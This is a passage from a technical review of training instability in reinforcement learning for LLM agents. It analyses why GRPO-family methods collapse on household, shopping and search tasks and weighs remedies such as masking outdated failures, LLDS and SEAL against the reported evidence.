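CISPO and SAPO did badly on ALFWorld with both model sizes, and on Sokoban, but were close to GRPO on WebShop. Long trajectories can't fully explain this, because Sokoban and WebShop both allowed 15 turns.

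Other teams have had better results with both methods. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. GSPO and GRPO collapsed early, while SAPO kept improving. They made only four updates per batch, and nearly all the ratios they measured on such data were close to 1, so the weak lower limit may have done little harm.

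That explanation does not work as well for CISPO, which *MiniMax-M1* used with 16 updates per batch. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes large-scale agent training with an adapted version of CISPO. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance of the recent algorithms tested. CISPO therefore does not always lead to collapse, and it is still unclear what made these ALFWorld runs vulnerable. Some later agent work has nonetheless chosen GSPO for stability, including *ACLArena* (2026), which uses it in every stage of multi-stage training.

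### The turns behind the drift

To find the source of the collapse, Wang and colleagues first counted the tokens that GRPO's clipping would have excluded. In the SAPO run, the number grew rapidly during the collapse, and most of these tokens had negative advantages and low ratios. Stable runs had few tokens that clipping would have excluded, and about as many had been pushed too far down in probability as too far up.

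They then sorted the turns into eight groups by the sign of the advantage, whether the ratio was above or below 1, and whether entropy was high or low. They calculated each group's share of the KL divergence from the reference model. As SAPO collapsed, the share from turns with negative advantages and ratios below 1 rose abruptly, and the same happened with CISPO, while entropy made less difference.

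Some of this pattern would probably appear whatever caused the collapse. If five of eight trajectories succeed, three have negative advantages, but if only one succeeds, seven do. Failed trajectories also tend to use all 50 turns, so they contribute more samples. And a negative advantage is supposed to lower a token's ratio.

There is also a plausible mechanism by which these turns do damage. Lowering a token's probability raises the probability of the alternatives, and Gao and colleagues point out that only a few tokens in the vocabulary are suitable at any position. At a closing tag only one is suitable, so lowering the probability of a correctly placed tag in a failed trajectory makes a format error more likely.

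Gao and colleagues changed SAPO's temperature for negative advantages to test whether these matter more than positive ones. Training was most stable at 1.05 and least stable at 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the change alters the update to a token with a ratio of 0.5 by only about 1%. Either many small differences accumulated or chance played a part. Wang and colleagues tried much higher temperatures, which weaken updates to low-ratio tokens far more. Success fell by 9.85 points at a temperature of 2 and by another 9.20 at 3. If updates to low-ratio tokens were the only problem, higher temperatures should have helped, although they may also have weakened useful updates to tokens with positive advantages.

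*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) provides independent support. In its experiments, training reused old data under very loose clipping limits, and negative-advantage tokens with low ratios appeared before the collapse. Because they appeared first, they are harder to dismiss as a by-product of the collapse.

### Removing outdated failures

If these turns cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. Wang and colleagues multiplied each turn's contribution by a mask, which they took from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025):

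$$M_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_i<0 \text{ and } -\dfrac1{T_i}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log\rho_{i,t}>\delta\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The sum measures how much less probable the turn's tokens have become, on average, since the model wrote them. If the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.9, the sum is about 0.105. The mask drops the turn if the sum exceeds the threshold $\delta$ and the advantage is negative. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a model learns a lot from its own mistakes, but mistakes it has become much less likely to make can mislead it.

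Wang and colleagues also tried two other remedies. One raised the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.05. The other used 1,024 samples per update instead of 256, so the model was updated fewer times on the same data.

| ALFWorld success | CISPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.42 | 25.16 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 38.46 | 48.05 |
| Larger updates | 21.59 | 64.30 |
| Mask | 78.88 | 76.92 |

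The mask worked best for both methods and kept KL divergence and gradient norms steady. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger KL penalty constrained training too much. That fits the CISPO result, but the same penalty nearly doubled SAPO's success. Larger updates helped SAPO even more and hurt CISPO badly, so slowing changes to the policy is not a reliable remedy on its own.

The mask raised success by 24 points for CISPO and 52 for SAPO, which is probably too much to be ordinary variation between runs. *SAPO* (2026), which proposes an unrelated method with the same abbreviation, trained GRPO on ALFWorld with three seeds and found a standard deviation of 3.6 points. A collapse can happen by chance, but both methods would be unlikely to fail without the mask and succeed with it by coincidence.

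The experiment is good evidence that the collapse in these runs required updates from outdated failures. It is weaker evidence that the collapse depended on the negative sign of those updates, because the mask also reduces the amount of outdated data. A useful control would have been to drop the same number of turns at random, or to drop outdated turns with positive advantages.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, made a related comparison with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Accuracy on competition mathematics was 75.63% when they masked outdated responses with either positive or negative advantages, and 60.28% when they masked only those with negative advantages. On a programming benchmark, the scores were 50.58% and 42.22%. Outdated successes can therefore also do harm, at least on tasks with a single response. Masking both kinds removed about half of all responses, so discarding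 a lot of data does not necessarily slow learning.

The mask may also help by removing whole turns. GRPO already ignores a negative-advantage token whose ratio has fallen below 0.8, but it keeps making the other tokens in the turn less likely, including correctly placed tags whose probabilities have barely changed. GSPO and the mask can exclude the entire turn. GSPO, masked CISPO and masked SAPO all scored between 76.9% and 78.9%, well above GRPO. In mathematics experiments, the 2025 paper *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* found almost identical learning curves for GSPO with and without the sequence ratio as a weight, which also suggests that the benefit comes from excluding sequences. Adding only GRPO's lower cut-off to CISPO would separate the two effects. If success stayed near 62%, removing whole turns would be responsible for the rest of the gain.

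An average over a turn can miss a change in a single tag. If a closing tag becomes ten times less probable and the other 299 tokens do not change, the average absolute log ratio is only 0.008. Zhang and colleagues average absolute values because changes in opposite directions would otherwise cancel, as the logarithms of 10 and 0.1 do. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead judges each sequence by its worst position, which would be better for catching a damaged tag.

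### Whether the format loss was a cause or a symptom

The format loss in these runs looks mainly like a symptom of the drift, since preventing the drift was enough to keep the format usable. The mask doesn't check tags, yet masked runs succeeded on more than three quarters of the tasks, which would be impossible if most of their actions were invalid.

Once it began, though, the loss of formatting probably made the collapse worse. An agent that writes an invalid action loses a turn and is more likely to fail, and failure produces more negative advantages, which lower the probability of more tokens, including tags. It's unclear from the reported curves how much this feedback contributed, because valid actions dropped at about the same time as gradients and KL divergence exploded.

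*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) gives format a more central role in the collapse. In failed runs of PPO, most tokens outside the clipping range were angle brackets and other structural symbols. In one output from step 243, opening think tags appear at random among medical terms. The paper argues that format tokens are especially vulnerable to unstable updates because they occur so often, and that once the format breaks, tool calls fail and training collapses.

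Automatically repairing malformed tags before the ALFWorld environment parses them could test whether broken tags cause the collapse in success. If success still collapsed around step 130, the format loss would be only a symptom, but if it didn't, broken tags would be a necessary step in causing the collapse.

### Data that lag behind the policy

Outdated data can lower performance without causing a collapse. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues collected 8, 16 or 32 groups of trajectories before updating the model, and kept the size of each update the same. The more groups they collected, the older the data was by the time the model finished learning from it. Success on ALFWorld fell from 60.80% to 58.38% and then 52.71%. The first drop is small enough to be due to chance, but a mathematics task showed the same trend. First-attempt accuracy on competition problems fell from 26.95%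 to 24.22% and then 19.53%.

More extreme lag can end a run. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), the model learned from data that were ten steps old, and a few trajectories came to dominate the updates. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the importance weight of trajectory $i$. If one of 32 trajectories has a weight of 31 and the others have a weight of 1, the batch is worth only about four equally weighted trajectories. As the effective sample size collapsed, KL divergence exploded and the reward dropped abruptly. *BAPO* (2025) found a more gradual version of the problem with GRPO, in which older data led to more clipped tokens, a faster loss of entropy and less stable training.

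Making several updates per batch causes lag. Differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model have a similar effect, even before the first update.

### How filtering can remove the lesson about format

Dynamic filtering discards groups in which every trajectory succeeds or every trajectory fails, and samples new ones to replace them. It comes from DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, and is meant to avoid updates on groups with zero advantage. With a format penalty, however, a group of failures can have nonzero advantages if some trajectories followed the format and others did not. The filter used by Wang and colleagues checks only task success, so it discards these groups too.

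The filter discards the groups from which a model can learn most about format. In the earlier example with the household agents' rewards, a format error stood out clearly when every trajectory in the group failed, but hardly at all once another trajectory succeeded. The format penalty therefore has little effect in the groups that the filter keeps.

The format-validity curves in the paper's Appendix G fit this explanation. On ALFWorld and WebShop, filtering made the format less stable when Wang and colleagues added it to GRPO, but the format stayed stable when they added filtering to GIGPO, the method from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*.

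GIGPO adds a second advantage for each turn. It finds turns in which different trajectories reached exactly the same situation, such as standing in front of the same closed fridge, and compares what happened afterwards:

$$A'_{i,k}=A_i+\omega\,A^{\text{step}}_{i,k}$$

$A_i$ is the usual advantage of trajectory $i$, $A^{\text{step}}_{i,k}$ compares its turn $k$ with the other turns from the same situation, and $\omega$ is a weight. Later rewards count for less, which may help preserve the format because a malformed action wastes a turn and delays success. With a discount of 5% per turn, a reward of 10 that arrives one turn later counts as 9.5, so GIGPO can penalize the error even in a trajectory that eventually succeeds. Wang and colleagues attribute the stability more generally to the greater variety of GIGPO's advantages.

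The effect of filtering on success is less tidy:

| Method | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 8B | WebShop, 4B | WebShop, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.36 | 50.92 | 57.71 | 73.98 |
| GRPO with filtering | 49.58 | 38.11 | 46.17 | 76.52 |
| GIGPO | 81.09 | 80.03 | 56.55 | 78.91 |
| GIGPO with filtering | 60.55 | 60.27 | 76.82 | 82.42 |

Filtering improved GIGPO's success on WebShop but lowered it by about 20 points on ALFWorld with both models, although Wang and colleagues conclude that filtering benefits GIGPO. The format remained stable in the GIGPO runs, so losing the training signal about format can't explain the drop. A shortage of usable groups might explain it. Raising the limit on resampling attempts from two to three increased success by 22.15 points, so the filter may often have failed to find enough replacements within two attempts.

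A different filter could preserve the training signal from format penalties by discarding a group only if all its rewards, including those penalties, were equal. Ranking groups by reward spread, as in the RAGEN experiments, would not preserve this signal, because a single penalty of 0.1 among eight failures gives a spread of only 0.03, which would put the group near the bottom of the ranking. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) also keeps failed groups, but to learn more about the task rather than the format.

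### SAMPO

Wang and colleagues combined GSPO's sequence-level clipping, GIGPO's advantages and dynamic filtering in a method they call Stable Agentic Multi-turn Policy Optimization (SAMPO). It had the highest success rate of the methods they compared on ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban. On ALFWorld it reached 92.72% with the 4-billion-parameter model and 97.71% with the 8-billion-parameter one, and its training curves showed no collapse.

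The clipping and the turn-level advantages each helped on ALFWorld when used alone, so combining them could plausibly help more. The effect of filtering within SAMPO is harder to judge. Filtering reduced ALFWorld success in all four direct comparisons, and Wang and colleagues do not report a version of SAMPO without it. Sequence-level clipping may make filtering safe, or SAMPO may succeed on ALFWorld despite the filter.

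## Search and shopping agents: when penalties on wrong answers spread

Masking outdated failures stopped the collapse in the ALFWorld runs, but fresh failures can also do harm. An update that lowers the probability of a wrong trajectory can also lower that of a similar trajectory that is correct and well-formed. Two studies propose this effect as the cause of collapse, one in search agents and one mainly in household and shopping agents. The search-agent study measured the effect directly. Both studies have weaker evidence that it causes collapse, partly because the remedies that worked might also help if collapse had another cause.

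### Search-R1 and its unstable GRPO runs

The search agents follow the design of Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Questions in the latter usually need only one search. Each query returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

In a run with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, responses became much shorter over the first 100 steps as the model dropped filler words. It then learned to search more often, and the reward rose substantially. The best version answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for a model that had no such training and received the passages from a single search.

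That version used PPO. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable. This may be because PPO's value function, unlike GRPO's group average, can give a good search a different advantage from the wrong answer that follows it.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng and colleagues, in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trace the GRPO collapses to "lazy likelihood displacement", in which training barely raises the probability of a correct response, or even lowers it. The term comes from earlier work on single-turn tasks, *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), which links the effect to a known weakness of methods that train on pairs of better and worse answers.

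For a correct trajectory of several turns, displacement occurs if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big[\log\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},o_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},o_{<t})\Big]\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the model's text in turn $t$, and $y_{<t}$ and $o_{<t}$ are its earlier text and the search results so far. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the policies before and after training, and $\epsilon$ is a small or non-positive constant. A sum of −0.7 means the correct trajectory has become half as probable. The search results affect the probabilities as context, but their tokens don't count towards the sum.

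Deng and colleagues tested for this at several points in the training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They took the first 50 training questions, sampled eight trajectories for each, and kept the questions with both correct and wrong trajectories. For each question, they applied one GRPO update, measured how the probability of the correct trajectories changed, and then restored the weights. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct trajectories less probable for more than half of the questions.

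This is the most direct evidence in either study, because it follows fixed trajectories through a known update. But it covers at most 50 questions and one model, and a single update can't show how the losses add up over a run.

### A slow decline before the crash

In the run that Deng and colleagues describe, the probability of correct responses hardly changed at first while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the probability declined slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradient norm surged and the reward began to fall.

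Entropy also rose slowly at first and then steeply. Response length and the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant, so tracking them would have given no warning. Tracking the probability of correct responses would have given about 60 steps' notice.

Deng and colleagues call the last stage a "death spiral". As the model loses confidence, its wrong trajectories contain more improbable tokens. These produce larger gradients, so the penalties on wrong trajectories grow and make the correct ones even less probable.

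### Correct searches inside wrong trajectories

The spread of penalties should be worst when wrong trajectories contain many correct steps. Deng and colleagues counted the first search in a wrong trajectory as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a correct trajectory. By step 140, about 60% of the first searches in wrong trajectories were correct by this measure. The probability of the model's first action also fell faster than that of its second, even though the first searches were getting better.

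Wu and colleagues found something similar in their own runs with Qwen2.5-7B. In 44% of the intermediate steps that GRPO penalized, every retrieved document had also appeared in a successful trajectory for the same question. Human annotators judged 89 of 100 sampled steps of this kind helpful.

In one example from Deng and colleagues, the question is who won the 2015 National Rugby League grand final. Two trajectories make nearly the same search and retrieve the same passages, but one answers "North Queensland Cowboys" and gets a reward of 1, while the other answers "North Queensland" and gets 0. GRPO then lowers the probability of the second trajectory's search and tags, even though they are almost identical to those in the first. A word-overlap reward would have given the shorter answer 0.8, but partial credit doesn't always prevent collapse. Wu and colleagues used such a reward, and their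 runs also collapsed.

In another example, the model has to name the main character in *Green Eggs and Ham*. It writes a long block of nonsensical reasoning and ends its turn without a search or an answer. After a format reminder from the environment, it searches correctly but answers "The first-person narrator" instead of "Sam-I-Am". Penalizing the nonsense and the format error is desirable, but the same penalty also applies to the well-formed search that followed, and the gradient is large because the trajectory is long and improbable.

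### A penalty on lost probability

Deng and colleagues' remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when good trajectories lose probability. For token $k$ in turn $t$ of trajectory $i$, let $d_{i,t,k}$ be its log-probability under the policy that generated the batch minus its log-probability under the current policy. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{LLDS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i:\,A_i\ge0}\ \sum_t\ \mathbf 1\Big[\sum_k d_{i,t,k}>0\Big]\sum_k\max(0,\,d_{i,t,k})$$

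where $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in these trajectories, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out trajectories with negative advantages. A turn counts only if it has become less probable as a whole, and then only the tokens that lost probability add to the penalty. For example, if one token has $d=0.3$ and another has $d=-0.1$, the turn contributes 0.3. If the values are 0.1 and −0.3, it contributes nothing. Training minimises the GRPO loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{LLDS}}$.

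| Average correct answers (%) | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 39.6 | 48.3 |

The GRPO scores come from Jin and colleagues' best checkpoints before collapse. The 3-billion-parameter base model tended to search only once per question. A version of LLDS with weaker protection for answer tokens encouraged further searches and raised the model's score to 44.0%. This is a relative gain of 41%, although the abstract reports a gain of 45.2%.

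All four models collapsed within 300 steps under ordinary GRPO, and none did with LLDS, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The strength of the penalty also mattered. The 3-billion-parameter instruct model collapsed around step 200 without the penalty and around step 220 with $\lambda=0.01$, but was still stable at step 500 with $\lambda=0.2$. GSPO, which had been stable on ALFWorld, also collapsed on these search tasks, and adding LLDS raised its score from 33.1% to 45.1%.

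The penalty compares the current policy with the one that generated the batch, so it is zero until the policy changes. The batch sizes imply two updates per batch. If each trajectory is used in only one of them, the penalty has no effect in the first update, and in the second it can only respond to losses caused by updates on other trajectories. Its large effect therefore suggests that updates on some trajectories cause substantial losses on others.

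Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, explain the same collapse differently. They argue that tokens in successful trajectories become so improbable that their importance ratios approach zero. These tokens then contribute almost nothing to the update, so the model can't recover them. Their remedy adds $\gamma\log\rho$ to the objective when the advantage is positive and the ratio $\rho$ is below 1. This is nearly the same penalty as LLDS, but without the condition on the whole turn and with a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The result was also nearly the same, at 44.2% for the 3-billion-parameter instruct model. A penalty on lost probability should help whatever caused the loss, so its success can't show which explanation is right.

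### Balancing rewards and penalties

Wu and colleagues came closer to testing the negative updates directly. They found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. Since the advantages in a group sum to zero, the imbalance presumably arises because wrong trajectories contain more tokens or reach the later turns more often.

They then scaled up the positive advantages at one step of each trajectory to match the negative ones. On Qwen2.5-3B, an exact match worked best. With less scaling, the model's language deteriorated and the run eventually collapsed, while with more, training was stable but reached a lower reward. This supports the view that collapse depends on how strongly penalties outweigh rewards. Adding a KL penalty to their Search-R1 runs did not prevent collapse.

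The opening think tag seems to have been especially vulnerable. GRPO's clipping affected each of the tag's two main pieces more than 5,400 times, compared with 102 times for the next most common token. After the collapse, many outputs were just the same pieces repeated. When Wu and colleagues put the tag into the prompt so the model didn't have to write it, Qwen2.5-7B completed all 205 training steps, whereas the ordinary run had collapsed at step 58. About 7% of the outputs were still close to nonsense, and these disappeared only after the team also reduced the penalties on useful searches and balanced the advantages.

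Wu and colleagues also tried the likelihood penalty. It prevented collapse on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B but never produced a usable model on Qwen2.5-3B, although Deng and colleagues had succeeded with that size. The two teams used different training questions, learning rates and rewards. It is hard to tell which difference mattered because, according to *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), earlier work had not compared retrieval, rewards and training data in one controlled set-up. The reward alone can change how an agent fails. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found that Search-R1 agents trained on F1 can collapse by leaving out the answer.

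### Why agents learn the format first

The second study, *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (May 2026), tracks the output format from the time the models learn it. Li and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the one-line penalty, trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld and WebShop. They used both GRPO and GIGPO, with groups of eight trajectories. Entropy fell at first, then rose sharply, subsided and rose again. The team calls the sharp rises eruptions.

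Li and colleagues explain the surge in valid actions during the first phase with a lemma that assumes a reward of 1 for a trajectory that is both well-formed and correct, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward $R$ is then the probability of satisfying both conditions, which factorizes in two ways:

$$R=p_{\text{sem}}\,q_{\text{fmt}\mid\text{sem}}=p_{\text{fmt}}\,q_{\text{sem}\mid\text{fmt}}$$

$p_{\text{sem}}$ and $p_{\text{fmt}}$ are the probabilities of a correct trajectory and a well-formed one. $q_{\text{fmt}\mid\text{sem}}$ is the probability that a correct trajectory is well-formed, and $q_{\text{sem}\mid\text{fmt}}$ is the reverse. Differentiating gives

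$$\nabla R=q_{\text{fmt}\mid\text{sem}}\nabla p_{\text{sem}}+p_{\text{sem}}\nabla q_{\text{fmt}\mid\text{sem}}$$

$$\nabla R=q_{\text{sem}\mid\text{fmt}}\nabla p_{\text{fmt}}+p_{\text{fmt}}\nabla q_{\text{sem}\mid\text{fmt}}$$

The first line weights an improvement in format by $p_{\text{sem}}$, and the second weights an improvement in correctness by $p_{\text{fmt}}$. Format improvements therefore get the larger weight when the model is better at the task than at the format. For example, if correctness and format are independent, with $p_{\text{sem}}=0.5$ and $p_{\text{fmt}}=0.1$, the expected reward is 0.05. Raising $p_{\text{fmt}}$ by 0.1 doubles the reward to 0.10, while raising $p_{\text{sem}}$ by 0.1 increases it only to 0.06.

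The lemma concludes that format learning dominates the updates, but the proof doesn't establish this. It compares the weights and not the gradients they multiply, so it doesn't show how easily training can change each probability. The lemma also assumes an all-or-nothing reward, while the experiments used the household agents' reward, which subtracts only 0.1 for a format error. The surge in valid actions is better evidence for the conclusion than the lemma is.

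This early learning requires some correct formatting to reinforce. Li and colleagues report that the Llama instruct models could not produce valid trajectories at any point in reinforcement learning, so the team first had to train them further on part of the OpenManus agent data. After that, the first phase was much shorter or almost absent, presumably because the models had already learned the format.

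### How one trajectory's gradient moves another

Once most trajectories are valid, the wrong ones look much like the correct ones. To see why that matters, let $\ell_i$ be the log-probability of trajectory $i$ and $g_i$ its gradient. After a small update with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability changes by about

$$\Delta\ell_i\approx\eta\sum_{j=1}^{G}A_j\,(g_i\cdot g_j)$$

The inner product $g_i\cdot g_j$ measures how far a change that favours trajectory $j$ also favours trajectory $i$. If it is positive and $A_j$ is negative, the penalty on $j$ spreads to $i$. Li and colleagues split the inner product into two parts:

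$$g_i\cdot g_j=\sum_{k,k'}(q_{i,k}\cdot q_{j,k'})\,(h_{i,k}\cdot h_{j,k'})+\sum_{k,k'}u_{i,k}\cdot u_{j,k'}$$

- $h_{i,k}$ is the hidden state before token $k$ of trajectory $i$, a vector that the network computes from all the preceding text.
- $W$ is the output matrix, which turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
- $q_{i,k}$ is the prediction error. It is a vector with 1 for the token that the model wrote and 0 for all others, minus the model's predicted probabilities.
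- $u_{i,k}=J_{i,k}^{\top}W^{\top}q_{i,k}$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to all the weights other than $W$. The matrix $J_{i,k}$ describes how the hidden state responds to small changes in those weights.

The first sum is the effect through the output matrix. Each pair of tokens contributes the similarity of their prediction errors multiplied by the similarity of their hidden states. The second sum is the effect through the rest of the network, and it has no simple relation to how similar the hidden states are. The identity is exact, but it doesn't establish which sum is larger.

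Similar hidden states increase the magnitude of the first sum, but its sign depends on the tokens. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, their prediction errors are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with an inner product of −0.5. Penalizing one token then raises the probability of the other, as it should when a wrong answer competes with a correct one. If both trajectories contain the same token, such as a closing tag, the inner product is positive, and penalizing the token in one trajectory also lowers its probability in the other.

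A tag that the model writes with near certainty is fairly safe from these penalties at first. If the tag has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.01, the squared length of the model's prediction error is 0.0002. If the tag's probability falls to 0.5, that figure rises to 0.5, which is 2,500 times as large. The tag becomes more exposed to the penalties as its probability falls, which may be why format failures tend to appear suddenly.

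In a simple example, one correct trajectory has an advantage of +1 and one wrong trajectory has an advantage of −1. The correct trajectory's gradient has length 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. The cosine of the angle between the two trajectories' gradients measures how closely they point in the same direction.

| Length of wrong trajectory's gradient | Cosine | Change in correct log-probability | Change in wrong log-probability |
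|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.004 | −0.034 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.006 | −0.024 |
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.002 | −0.002 |

In the second row, the inner product of the two gradients is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The correct trajectory gains 0.01 × 1 from its own reward and loses 0.01 × 1.6 through the penalty on the wrong trajectory. Both trajectories become less probable, so outputs outside the group gain probability, and some of those outputs may be malformed.

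The third row shows that, besides being similar, the wrong trajectory must have the larger gradient. A corollary in Li and colleagues' appendix requires both conditions. Wrong trajectories can have larger gradients because their tokens are less probable, as Deng and colleagues found after step 80, or because they are longer. Length matters less in the original GRPO formula, which divides by the number of tokens, a step that Li and colleagues' analysis leaves out.

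### From lost probability to rising entropy

Another lemma connects these losses to entropy. If $H$ is the entropy over complete trajectories $y$ and $t$ is training time, then

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-\operatorname{Cov}\Big(\log\pi(y),\ \frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y)\Big)$$

The covariance is over trajectories sampled from the policy. It is negative when the most probable trajectories lose probability, and entropy then rises. With two possible outputs, changing their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.50.

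This proof still needs evidence that the covariance was negative in the actual runs. As evidence, Li and colleagues point to a decline in the average log-probability of valid and correct trajectories. But they calculated this average from the trajectories sampled at each step, and entropy is the average negative log-probability of what the policy samples. When nearly all samples are valid, the two curves measure almost the same thing, so one can hardly explain the other. Deng and colleagues' single-update test avoids this problem because the trajectories stay the same.

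The gradients provide more independent evidence. In a WebShop run with Llama3.2-3B, Li and colleagues calculated the average inner product of each trajectory's gradient with the gradients in its group. Just before an eruption, trajectories with negative advantages had higher averages than those with positive advantages. Afterwards the difference mostly disappeared and partly reversed. The timing fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only one eruption.

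The evidence on hidden states is less convincing. Correct and wrong trajectories overlapped on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task, and agent trajectories clustered more tightly than answers to UltraFeedback's general prompts. Tight clusters are to be expected when every task uses the same prompt template. Li and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over each response, but the identity depends on individual tokens.

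In the third phase, entropy subsides. Li and colleagues argue that a more random policy samples more varied trajectories, whose gradients interfere less. In their account, the correct trajectories then regain probability and the policy concentrates on them, which makes the samples more similar and leads to the next eruption. No lemma covers this phase, and other forces, such as the KL penalty, could produce the same cycle. Increasing the variety of sampled trajectories before an eruption, perhaps with a higher sampling temperature, would test whether similarity triggers it.

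Entropy can also fall without the model recovering. In Wu and colleagues' collapsed runs, entropy first rose as the text turned into a mixture of letters and symbols. Entropy then fell because the model had begun repeating single words, while the probabilities of the tokens it sampled kept declining.

### Bad habits that still earn a reward

An eruption can leave lasting damage even if the success rate recovers. Li and colleagues examined 1,024 trajectories at each of several checkpoints. During eruptions, the agents repeated more sentences and selected more product attributes that were not on the web page. They also made more format errors, including misuse of the special tokens that mark the parts of a response. Some of these behaviors persisted after entropy fell, and some became more common.

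The reward helps to explain why. Suppose four of eight trajectories succeed and one of those four contains a format error. In these runs, the trajectory with the error earns 9.9, the other three successes earn 10, and the failures earn 0. The trajectory with the error therefore gets an advantage of 0.98, compared with 1.00 for the other successes, so training reinforces its misplaced token almost as strongly as the correct tokens in the others. The reward does not penalize repeated sentences.

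The worst case was Llama3.2-1B on WebShop, where the reward dropped to zero after an eruption. Li and colleagues call this a semantic collapse, so it may not have started with format errors.

### SEAL

If similar hidden states cause the interference, separating correct from wrong trajectories should reduce it. Li and colleagues therefore add a small classifier that reads the hidden state at each token and predicts whether the trajectory is correct. Their method, Separation-Enhanced Agent Learning (SEAL), has no connection with the tool-calling study of the same name. It minimises

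$$L=L_{\text{RL}}-\frac{\alpha}{\sum_iT_i}\sum_{i,t}\Big[z_i\log p_{i,t}+(1-z_i)\log(1-p_{i,t})\Big]$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss and $\alpha$ is the weight of the added term. $T_i$ is the number of tokens in trajectory $i$, $z_i$ is 1 if the trajectory is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $p_{i,t}$ is the classifier's predicted probability that it is correct. The added term changes the language model as well as the classifier, so it encourages hidden states that differ between correct and wrong trajectories. The finished agent doesn't need the classifier.

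| WebShop success (%) | GRPO | GRPO with SEAL | GIGPO | GIGPO with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0 | 79.69 | 75.00 | 78.90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.04 | 81.25 | 71.88 | 80.47 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 63.28 | 77.73 | 71.88 | 78.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.95 | 80.08 | 75.00 | 79.69 |

SEAL also made the entropy spikes smaller and reduced sentence repetition. The most striking result is the small Llama model's jump from 0% to 79.69%, but Li and colleagues report repeated runs only for the two larger models. The small model also reached 75% with GIGPO alone, and 82.60% on ALFWorld with ordinary GRPO, so its collapse was specific to one combination of task and algorithm and may have been partly due to chance. Over three seeds with GRPO, SEAL raised WebShop success from 67.1% to 77.0% for Llama3.2-3B, but only from 77.0% to 77.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a gain within the variation between runs.

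These results show that SEAL can help, but they don't confirm that it works by reducing interference, because a classifier can separate hidden states that remain very similar. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a classifier can separate them perfectly by the sign of the second number. SEAL also can't separate the trajectories at points where their text so far is identical, because the model computes the same hidden state for both.

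The classifier may help in a different way, by providing a learning signal that does not depend on the advantages. Even if every trajectory in a group fails, the labels still train the model to recognise failure. Comparing the gradient inner products with and without SEAL would show whether it reduces interference. A run with randomly assigned labels would show whether separating correct from wrong trajectories matters.

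## Mathematics with a code tool: malformed turns and credit for tool calls

An agent that solves mathematics problems by writing and running Python can fail in two ways that look alike in a reward curve. It can write a turn without a complete program, which is a format failure, or it can write a complete program that crashes, which reflects how well the model uses the tool. Researchers propose overlapping causes for the two, because penalizing wrong trajectories, which hurt the search agents, also penalizes well-formed code.

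### Improbable tokens after tool output

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters using GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first. The model reasons, writes a block of Python and stops. An interpreter runs the code, and the output enters the context after the words "Code Execution Result:". The model can then write more code or give its final answer.

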